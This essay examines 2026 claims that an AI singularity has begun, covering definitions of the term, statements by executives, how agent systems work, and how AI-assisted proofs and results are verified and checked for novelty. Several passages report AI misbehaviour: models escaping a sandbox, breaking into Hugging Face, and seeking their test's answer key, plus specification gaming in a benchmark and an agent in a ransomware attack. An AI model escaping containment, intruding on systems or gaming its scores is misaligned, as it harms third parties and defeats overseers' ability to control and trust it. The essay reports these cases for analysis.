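# Has a singularity begun? How to judge claims that AI agents are already inventing

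## The claim that the singularity has begun, and the terms needed to test it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, driven by machines that improve machines, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. For most of its history the idea concerned the future, but in 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, announced that the singularity had begun. People who agree usually point to agent systems, which combine language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge quantities of it) with software that lets the models use tools and act over many steps. By late November such systems had helped produce proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic said its Claude models wrote most of the new code in its codebase.

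Whether the announcement is true depends on what "singularity" means, and the people who made it did not all mean the same thing. Altman's remark was more a claim about the word than about any new capability, as Shivam observed a few days later in *AI singularity explained*.

### What the word meant before 2026

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "singularity" to mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than fast growth. Let x be the capability of AI systems and k a constant. If x grows at a rate of kx, it grows exponentially, so it doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every future date. If x grows at a rate of kx², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x passes every limit as time approaches 1/(kx₀), where x₀ is its starting value. No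 real quantity does that, so the equation must fail before then. But one can still check whether doubling times are shrinking, whereas under exponential growth they stay constant.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965, in an argument that the psychologist Gary Marcus quotes in full in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

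Researchers now call the loop in that argument recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. Such a loop can exist without leading to an intelligence explosion. Suppose one generation of AI makes its successor 10 per cent better, that successor makes the next one 5 per cent better, and the gains keep halving. The improvement is recursive, but the total never exceeds about 21 per cent. An intelligence explosion needs recursive self-improvement strong enough to keep accelerating without added human effort.

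Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, defined the singularity differently in a 1993 essay, as the point past which people can no longer foresee what happens because whatever shapes events is no longer human. He expected the trigger to be a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", as quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

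These ideas usually appear together, but they don't have to. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, conceded to a reader of his newsletter that he had conflated the great transition with the intelligence explosion that might cause it. He now thinks a transition could come "any day now", well before any explosion.

### What the executives said

Musk made this kind of claim in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, and Marcus finds that he said similar things as far back as 2017. In March, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar-sounding but different claim, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across every kind of mental work) had effectively arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Huang has since dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

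On 19 May Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual developer conference with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said that on his interpretation the word means "the era that we're in". That sense is very undemanding, but he has a more demanding one for what comes next. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis* reports that he told an audience at the same conference that full AGI was a very few years away and would arrive gradually, not on a particular day, and that nobody could confidently predict what would follow. He proposed recognising it with an "Einstein test", in which a model is given only what people knew in 1901 to see whether it arrives at the discoveries Einstein published in 1905.

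The July statements came in the week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. On 25 July the Relentless podcast released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself and so bring about progress that people might struggle to control. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman spoke in the interview itself of an exponential curve on which no single moment stands out as the tipping point.

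That fits what Altman wrote a year earlier in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he declared that "the takeoff has started". His evidence was that scientists using AI reported being two or three times more productive, and that AI tools would help people build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code with no human involved. In his view, the singularity "happens bit by bit", and each wonder becomes routine before the next arrives.

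So whether the July sentence is true depends on what "singularity" means. If it means that people now use AI to make better AI, the sentence is true, and was probably already true in 2025. Good's sense requires the machine to do the designing itself, so the sentence is false by Altman's own description. Nobody seriously claims that it is true in Kurzweil's sense, which includes a merger of brains and computers. Vinge's sense, that the future becomes unpredictable, is hard to test because no one has said how badly forecasts must fail before the future counts as unpredictable.

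Musk's latest version is harder to interpret as a mild claim. On 22 November, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude, he wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence.

### The case that it has begun

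People who agree with Altman have a better argument than the one he gave on the podcast. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the investment firm Bridge Capital, made it to TechCentral in August 2026. He accepted the new results in proteins, materials and mathematics, but said what matters is that Claude will design and write the next version of Claude, with people overseeing only "at the edges". He thinks this loop is uneven but has started, and that no regulation will now stop it.

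This argument at least addresses the right question, but on the central point Sidley is forecasting, not describing something that has already happened. TechCentral points out that writing most of a company's code is different from designing a successor, which also takes decisions about architecture, training data and evaluation. Later statements from the companies are closer to Sidley's view. In October Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement), and in November OpenAI gave a new version of its Astra model a "High" rating for self-improvement, according to *2027*, a newsletter by the pseudonymous author The Random Archivist. But Brin was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which is still the larval form of RSI.

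Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, argued after the Riemann announcement that AI should soon be able to automate AI research, because that research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis". He said the systems now lack context and know-how more than raw intelligence (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). His argument assumes that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney deny this, and The Week quotes their view that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Their article *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) rejects Altman's claim.

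There is a concrete reason to side with them here. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so an AI system working in Lean can find out exactly whether each attempt is correct. Much of AI research has no such check. Someone has to choose the question, and may have to train a model at great expense to find out whether an idea was any good. Anthropic ran its own agents on an open-ended safety problem and they far outdid two human researchers, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. According to Shivam, the company's summary was that large gaps persist in a model's judgement about which goals to pursue.

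A newer argument rests on the number of recent results. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists results from one week of November: the Riemann proof, rival proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, and a proposed theory of quantum gravity. He writes that any one of them would have led the news a few years ago. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) covers mostly the same results and concludes that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", though it grants that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The list is striking, but it mixes proofs that computers have checked with a physics preprint that other researchers still dispute.

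### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that neither he nor Altman believes the threshold has been met. He pointed to Altman's own forecast that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a strong objection to the claim that a singularity has begun in Good's sense, but it does not count against the claim in the gentle sense. Even alarmed observers tend to describe superintelligence as something still to come. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November on experts who think it may arrive as soon as next year.

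"Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. The gaps between model releases illustrate his distinction. Shivam cites Forbes figures for Anthropic's releases. Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, the next frontier model followed in 186 days and the one after that in 73, and the average gap in 2026 was about 60 days. These gaps resemble the shrinking intervals of a true mathematical singularity, but they could shrink even if capability grew at a steady rate, because releases don't each add a fixed amount of improvement and companies choose version numbers partly for marketing.

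Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, then tried several definitions himself. On loss of control, he said that people can still switch the systems off, and that the Hugging Face break-in happened because a human at OpenAI launched the test without the ordinary safeguards. To test Good's definition, he used a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which includes writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. He counted at most two that current AI could do. He also cited companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people. This seems irrelevant, because none of the older definitions involves employment.

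His point about control is weaker than it sounds, because an off switch is little help to people who don't know there is something to switch off. TechCentral's chronology puts the break-in on a weekend in the middle of July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI needed a few more days to work out that the agent was its own. Still, a week of inattention at one company is far from showing that nobody can control the technology.

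The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered Musk in November by pointing out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. His objection, like the ten tasks, counts against the claim that a machine surpasses people at everything. Good defined his machine that way, but his argument uses only its ability to design better machines. A system that could not drive or write a decent screenplay might still set off an explosion if it were good enough at AI research. The economist Ajay Agrawal's point that AI systems "do not want anything" doesn't settle much either, since a machine that built better machines because people told it to would also satisfy Good's argument.

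Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing and can never return. Separately, he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's models lack continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn as they work. Using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

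If the black-hole comparison is right, the feeling that the singularity has arrived is weak evidence that it has. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, reached the same conclusion from the shape of the curve. An exponential looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so the sense of being at a critical point is "just a property of wherever you are". Altman had used the same image in his essay to reassure readers that the change would feel manageable. The image doesn't show whether a singularity is under way. That requires measurements, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at Wits University in Johannesburg, warned that the companies will at first hold much of the relevant evidence.

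### How an agent system works

Much of this dispute is about what "the AI" did, and "the AI" is usually a system of several parts. The central part is a language model, which takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Its internal numbers normally stay fixed after its developers finish training it. The scaffold, which some companies call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It passes the model's output to tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and gives the model the results. It also stores notes in files, which partly makes up for the model's lack of continual learning. It can start more copies of the model, called subagents, to work on separate parts of the task. A verifier is any procedure that checks whether an output is right, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a laboratory experiment.

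As a toy example of how the parts fit together, suppose someone types "Is n² + n + 41 prime for every whole number n from zero up?"

1. The scaffold sends the question to the model, with standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model's output is a plan: look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. The scaffold starts two subagents.
3. One subagent works out small cases by hand, finds a prime every time, and begins drafting a proof.
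4. The other writes a short program. It crashes. The scaffold returns the error message, the subagent writes a corrected version, and this one reports that n = 40 gives 1,681.
5. A verifier confirms that 1,681 is 41 × 41, so the number is not prime. The main model ends the proof attempt and writes up the answer.

Real runs have the same structure and can be much longer. Hugging Face's forensic report counted about 17,600 actions in the July intrusion, and the agent changed tactics whenever a route was blocked. In a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig analysed, an agent diagnosed and repaired its own failed login within 31 seconds.

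The July run also shows how a verifier can fail. OpenAI's test scored the models on finding and exploiting software flaws, but they tried to get the answer key, so a high score would have been a poor measure of skill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called this behavior reward hacking, meaning that a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend.

### From one result to a singularity

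It takes seven claims to get from "an agent system proved this" to "the singularity has begun", and people often jump from the first to the last.

1. **The result is correct.** Even a computer-checked proof leaves a question open, because the checker confirms that the proof fits the formal statement, and the formal statement may not say what mathematicians meant. Anthropic admitted of its complexity proof that only AI readers had judged this match. And a correct result can be old. The answer in the toy run is right, and mathematicians have known it since the eighteenth century.
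2. **It is new.** Novelty here means absence from earlier public knowledge. How far the result departs from known methods is a separate matter, and so is the question of who had the idea.
3. **The machine produced it.** The issue is autonomy, the share of the decisions leading to the result that the system made without human direction. When GPT-6 Astra led the detailed work on a problem in particle physics this November, the physicist Nathaniel Craig had supplied a strategy. Similar doubts surround the posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Suppose, though, that a system did everything itself. It may have done so once in a thousand attempts, and the other 999 don't get a press release.
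4. **It is not a rare success.** A system could succeed nearly every time and still only reach results that people were about to reach anyway.
5. **People would not soon have found it.** This is a claim about the counterfactual, what would have happened, and when, without the AI system. Anthropic and OpenAI posted their complexity proofs five hours apart, so the world would have lost very little had either company's system not existed. That says nothing about how long mathematicians would have needed with neither. But even a result that comes decades early may be an isolated one, or may pull experts away from other work in order to check it.
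6. **Discovery as a whole is faster.** To show this one needs a base rate, the frequency of comparable results before AI systems contributed. Mathematics could pass the test easily while AI research did not, if progress in AI depended mostly on chips and on slow experiments.
7. **AI improvement feeds on itself.** What matters is the feedback strength: how much further improvement in AI one unit of improvement causes through better AI research. Too little, and the loop fizzles like the one that stopped at 21 per cent.

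The claims follow the order of an argument from discoveries, but the last one doesn't strictly need the ones before it. AI could speed up its own development through thousands of dull engineering fixes, none of them new to the world or beyond a competent programmer. So if a celebrated proof turns out to owe more to its human author than the headlines suggested, the singularity claim loses that proof as evidence but isn't refuted. A proof could also pass every check that applies to a single result without showing whether AI is speeding up its own development.

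## Check that the result is correct

How sure we can be that an AI-assisted result is correct depends mostly on how it was checked. The main kinds of check, from strongest to weakest, are formal proof, exact recomputation, a hidden test set, laboratory replication, expert reading and review by another AI. The ranking is rough, and most claims allow only some of these checks. For example, no proof can show that a drug works, so a laboratory experiment is the best check on that claim even though it ranks fourth.

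### What each verifier can miss

A proof that has been checked in a formal language such as Lean has no gaps in its reasoning unless the checker is faulty, but the statement it proves can easily differ from the one people care about.

Exact recomputation means working out the same answer by a separate method. Early in 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, guessed a formula for a scattering amplitude (a quantity physicists use to predict how particles collide), and another OpenAI model proved it. The researchers then checked it by hand with an established method, the Berends–Giele recursion, and against several identities that a correct amplitude has to satisfy. A Lean user quoted their account in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026). Recomputation doesn't catch errors in cases that nobody recomputes. For example, the formula from the toy run, n² + n + 41, gives a prime for the first forty values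 of n but not for the next.

A hidden test set consists of problems or data that a system's developers have never seen, so the system can't have memorised the answers. For the First Proof challenge in February, mathematicians wrote ten research problems and kept them unpublished. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the company's Aletheia system solved six, the best result. A good score on a hidden test is weak evidence that a system can solve other kinds of problems. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because if a team submits a hundred versions and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

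Laboratory replication tests a claim by experiment. Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. But a drug that works on cells in a dish may not work in a patient, and a second laboratory that uses the same method may repeat the first one's mistake. Experiments are also slow, even in an automated laboratory, because cells take time to grow.

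Expert readers can judge whether an argument makes sense and whether it answers the right question, which no proof checker can do. But they get tired and skim steps that look routine. Even the author of a proof may not be sure of it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wanted a Lean version of one of his own theorems to convince himself that it was right. There are also few experts. Even before OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts at once in October, Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expected "proof indigestion" as AI systems produced proofs faster than people could review them.

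Review by another AI is the easiest check. In Aletheia, one part writes a proof in ordinary language, and another looks for flaws and reports them to the first. This removes a lot of bad proofs, but passing the review is a poor reason to announce a result, because the reviewer may miss the same errors as the writer, especially if both are copies of one model.

### Five checks on a formal proof

When someone says that a proof "checks in Lean", they could mean anything from one to all of the following.

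1. The formal statement means what the informal one says. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to judge this.
2. The code compiles, so Lean has accepted every step.
3. The theorem that compiled is the one in the announcement. In a project with thousands of files, it could instead be a special case with a similar name.
4. The proof uses no extra assumption. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. An author can also declare any sentence to be an axiom. One command lists everything that a theorem assumes, and for ordinary mathematics the list should contain at most three standard axioms.
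5. The checker has no bug. Lean's final check happens in a small piece of code called the kernel. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times explains.

A reader of Computational Complexity asked better-informed people about the fifth check and concluded that bugs in Lean show up only in examples built to trigger them, so a badly written statement is the more likely failure. Another reader replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might well find such a bug and use it. That worry is reasonable, since OpenAI's models tried to get the answer key to their own test in July. Running several separately written kernels is a good defence against such bugs, but it doesn't help with the first check. A commenter on John D. Cook's blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking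 about* (2026) wrote that formal verification doesn't answer the question "did I write down the right thing?"

An invented example shows how badly this can go. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In other words, there are numbers p and q such that p is prime, q is prime, and p + q = n. Suppose an AI system formalises it like this instead:

*For every even n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n.*

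The one-line proof sets both p and q to 4. Since 4 isn't prime, the "if" condition is false, and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. The code compiles, adds no extra assumptions and passes every kernel, but it proves nothing about primes because the statement uses "if" where it should use "and".

Real cases are harder to spot. In January 2026, months before OpenAI's announcement, somebody claimed to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, using a formal statement from a public collection. Tomas Skrivan, a Lean user, thought the statement was wrong (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2026). He remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated, and he objected that the statement treated a solution's time limit as a real number. The hard question is whether a solution lasts forever. Real numbers are finite, so presumably the statement only required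 a solution to last for a while, which mathematicians have known how to prove for decades.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any of four statements. Statement A says that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth in infinite space, and statement B says the same for a repeating box. Statements C and D say that, in those same two settings, some smooth flow stops being smooth under some smooth outside force.

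On 8 September OpenAI announced proofs of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid at rest that a smooth force stirs into a vortex. The vortex shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The proof is difficult because the terms in the equations become enormous and have to cancel almost perfectly, or the force would become infinite too. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model reached the argument 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying a Lean version.

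The Lean check persuaded many people quickly. It gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and Scientific American wrote that it "all but guarantees" correctness. That is fair if the formal statement is right, which people can check in this case by comparing it with a short official text written long before the proof.

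*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) raises a different objection, that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. It also argues that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem on a standard scale of computational difficulty, including the unsolvable problem of predicting whether a program will ever stop. If Hansen is right about the mismatch, the written proof could contain an error that Lean never checked, which matters to anyone hoping to learn from it. But the Lean proof doesn't depend on the prose, so the theorem would still be true. Hansen's general result is about all mathematical text, so experts can still agree on what one well-studied statement means.

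The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require that a solution be published in an approved outlet, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Official recognition therefore can't come before September 2028, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

Many mathematicians also wanted an answer for a fluid with no outside force, but OpenAI's blow-up needs a force designed to produce it. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that this caused controversy, because the central question was whether a fluid can blow up without one. A and C could both be true, since C allows an outside force and A doesn't, so even a correct proof of C leaves A open.

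Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same family of problems, and in September they announced blow-ups with a smooth force for three simpler systems, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed that work, and the earlier research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa behind it, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026). On 20 November, the same day as Alpöge's Riemann proof, the pair posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. Understanding AI correctly calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. Zero counts as a smooth force, so if the starting flow meets Clay's conditions for infinite space, the new theorem would prove C and also refute A.

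Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that experts expected the method might work. It involves numerically building an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proving that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao finds the general strategy clear but says the paper still needs work to become a proper, professionally written proof.

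So far, though, the stronger result is less well verified. A Lean version exists, but nobody outside the team had checked the claim in the days after the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted. Until they release it, everyone else has to take that part on trust. The team had reason to hurry because they feared that someone else would publish first. Computational Complexity had already observed in September that mathematicians were using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

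### VP and VNP

The problem of matching formal and informal statements is more serious in the rival proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November. Both companies claim that their proofs settle a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP. Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that a short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP also contains sums of a vast number of such polynomials, for which nobody knew a short way to compute the total. Valiant conjectured that no short way exists for some of these sums, so the two classes differ. His conjecture is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

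Both companies checked the steps of their proofs in Lean, the strongest kind of verifier. But Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, says that whether the Lean statements match the mathematical claims "was judged only by AI readers" (quoted in VentureBeat), the weakest kind of verifier.

A formaliser's mistake in the Lean definitions could make it easy to prove that VP and VNP differ. The definition of VP limits a polynomial's degree (its highest power) as well as the length of the computation, and the terms in VNP have to obey the same degree limit. Suppose the Lean code included this limit for VP but left it out for VNP. Starting from x and squaring n times gives x to the power 2ⁿ, which takes only n steps but has far too high a degree for VP. This polynomial would be in the miswritten VNP but not in VP, so a proof a few lines long would show that the two classes differ.

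An expert would probably notice this invented mistake, which is a reason to ask one. The definitions in a formal proof are usually far shorter than the proof, so a few specialists could read them without following the argument. Trying to prove in Lean that the two companies' statements are equivalent would also help. That would expose a mistake in just one of them, but not a misreading that both systems shared.

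### Results with no proof checker

On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. He worked on it with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). According to VentureBeat, he proposes a quantum version of Einstein's theory for empty four-dimensional spacetime and claims that it recovers several results physicists already trust, including Einstein's equations in the appropriate limit and the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, with a known small correction.

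Those are recomputations. Failing them would be a serious problem for a theory, but passing them is weaker evidence, because the answers were already in the literature and a long series of choices can unintentionally lead towards a known answer. Other approaches to quantum gravity also reproduce the entropy formula. Lean could in principle check the mathematics but not whether the theory describes the world, and the effects that would decide this are far too small for present experiments to detect.

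That leaves having experts read the preprint, and they haven't agreed about it. VentureBeat describes it as unverified and actively contested. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says in passing that the attempt to make a realistic theory failed. But a passing remark in an opinion essay shouldn't count for much more than the headlines asking whether Astra had found the theory of everything. Those headlines were wrong regardless, because a theory of empty spacetime leaves out matter. For now, the preprint is a proposal and shouldn't be counted as a discovery.

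A numerical score can mislead if the scoring rule has a loophole, even though it looks much easier to verify. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small labelled pictures. In one public contest, entrants train a program to label its test pictures with 94 per cent accuracy in as little time as possible on a single Nvidia A100 chip. An AI system from the company Hiverge holds the latest acknowledged record, about 23 per cent below the previous best of 2.59 seconds. *How much has discovery accelerated?* also lists a later claim of 1.828 seconds, which the contest has not acknowledged and which comes with "specification-gaming caveats" (specification gaming is another name for reward hacking).

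A timed contest can produce a misleading result in several ways. A program could do some of the work before the clock starts. Its developers could adjust it repeatedly to the same public test pictures, until it was good at those and no better at others. Or they could run it many times and report only the fastest run. In each case the recorded time could be accurate without showing that anyone had found a faster way to train. To rule this out, the organisers would have to read the code, time all of the work on their own machine over many runs, and test the trained program on pictures that its developers had never seen.

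## Check that the result is new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of them. On that list, "open" only means that Bloom doesn't know a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake, and most of their posts soon disappeared.

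People who knew about this episode still repeated the error. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had got from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. In January the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

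Google DeepMind's results from the same month give a rough idea of how often this happens. Its researchers ran Gemini on 700 conjectures marked "open" on Bloom's list. Of the thirteen they could close, they solved four themselves and found forgotten solutions to the other nine.

### How to search for an earlier answer

A search for earlier work has four steps. Suppose an agent that analyses blood-sugar readings announces a new way to measure a patient's total exposure to glucose. The method divides the area under the glucose curve into trapezoids and adds up their areas.

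1. **Break the result into claims.** The agent has made at least three: that trapezoids approximate the area under a curve, that the approximation is accurate enough for blood sugar, and that doctors could use it to compare patients. The first is centuries old, but the others might not be.
2. **Search under other terminology.** A search for "glucose exposure" leads to medical papers, which may never mention trapezoids. A search for ways to add up the area under a curve leads to any calculus textbook, where the method is called the trapezoidal rule. Language models are good at this kind of search. Terence Tao considers it their most immediate use in mathematics, and GPT-5's ten finds support him.
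3. **Ask specialists, including some from neighbouring fields.** One is not enough. Bloom probably knows the Erdős problems as well as anyone, and he had missed all ten papers.
4. **Look for the answer in the training data.** If it is there, the system may have reproduced it. Outsiders usually can't check, because companies rarely release their training data. Even an insider who searches for matching strings of words will miss an old idea in new words. Giving agents unpublished research questions avoids most of this problem.

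This procedure can show that a result is old, but it can't prove that one is new. An empty search is stronger evidence when many experts would have noticed an earlier solution. If hundreds of them have worked on a problem for decades, a published solution is unlikely to have escaped them all. If the problem is obscure, it's quite possible that only Erdős solved it, in a forgotten paper.

The system's own opinion that its result is new is very weak evidence. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly treated cosine learning-rate schedules as a creative breakthrough, although they have for years been a standard way to adjust how fast a model learns during training.

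Most systems that generate research ideas therefore include a separate novelty check. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* and built their own, ClaimNov, which judges each claim separately. They had a model disguise each of 95 recent machine-learning papers as a new proposal in four different ways. Each disguise could share at most 2 per cent of its six-word sequences with the original. ClaimNov caught 367 of the 380 disguises and named the correct source for 366.

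A check also has to let good ideas through. ClaimNov wrongly rejected 1.5 per cent of 400 ideas that researchers later published in some form. The older checks that caught the most copies also tended to reject the most good ideas. ClaimNov accepted 91 of 100 new proposals that each had one old contribution inserted, while the best existing check accepted 76.

ClaimNov's numerical score shows why novelty is hard to measure. ClaimNov compares a claim with at least ten earlier ones and scores each match from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (says the same thing). It then takes a weighted average, starting with the closest match and halving the weight each time. The weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to almost 2, so if the closest earlier claim is identical and the rest are unrelated, the average is about ½ and the claim is rated half new. But a single identical earlier claim means it isn't new at all. ClaimNov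 avoids this problem by leaving the final verdict to a language model that is given the individual matches.

The bigger limitation is that the original paper was always in a pool of at most twenty papers. Someone checking a real result has to find it among millions, which GPT-5 managed to do after Bloom had failed.

### Kinds of novelty

A result can be new to the system, new to the world or new in method, and it can be new in one of these ways without being new in the others. If the model that proved Problem 333 had never seen the 1977 paper, its proof was new to the system, but the answer wasn't new to the world. The product of two random fifty-digit numbers is almost certainly new to the world, although children learn the method for finding it. Someone who finds an unusual proof of Pythagoras' theorem has a new method for a very old result.

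Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, turn part of this distinction into two measurements. For a solution s that works, the performance gain is

G(s) = V(s) − V*,

where V(s) is the solution's score and V* is the best score anyone has achieved. Its novelty is

N(s) = the smallest distance D(s, h) between s and any known solution h.

A solution with high G and low N is a refinement, one with high N and a G of about zero is a new method that only matches existing performance, and one with high values of both is a breakthrough. On 18 engineering and scientific tasks, agents using models from 2025 fell well short of the best human solutions. Some of their methods were unusual, but they weren't reliable enough to improve the score. The novelty figures depend on the judgement of an AI, which estimated the distances.

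The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three forms of creativity. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity means finding new possibilities within a field's existing rules. Transformational creativity means changing those rules so that people can think things that were previously inconceivable, as happened with the invention of non-Euclidean geometry.

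Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that agents are capable of the first two but not the third. A language model chooses each action by predicting which text is likely to come next, so they think it can explore the space of human ideas but not leave it. They make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human text. This is a large exception, because developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers, even when the reasoning is unlike human writing. They also concede that a systematic test for transformational creativity may be impossible, which makes it hard to know whether they are right.

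Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, try to distinguish retrieval, search and discovery without relying on anyone's sense of what is new. They start from a system's schema, which lists the types of object the system can handle and the operations that turn one type into another. A schema for studying proteins might include structures, graphs of which parts touch, and equations. Retrieval adds an object that the schema already allows. Search finds a new combination within the schema. Discovery changes the schema by adding a type, an operation or a verifier.

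In their notation, a discovery is a map u: S → S′ from the old schema to a new one. The map has to carry the existing evidence across and pass a test. The discovery added whatever the new state contains beyond the evidence carried over.

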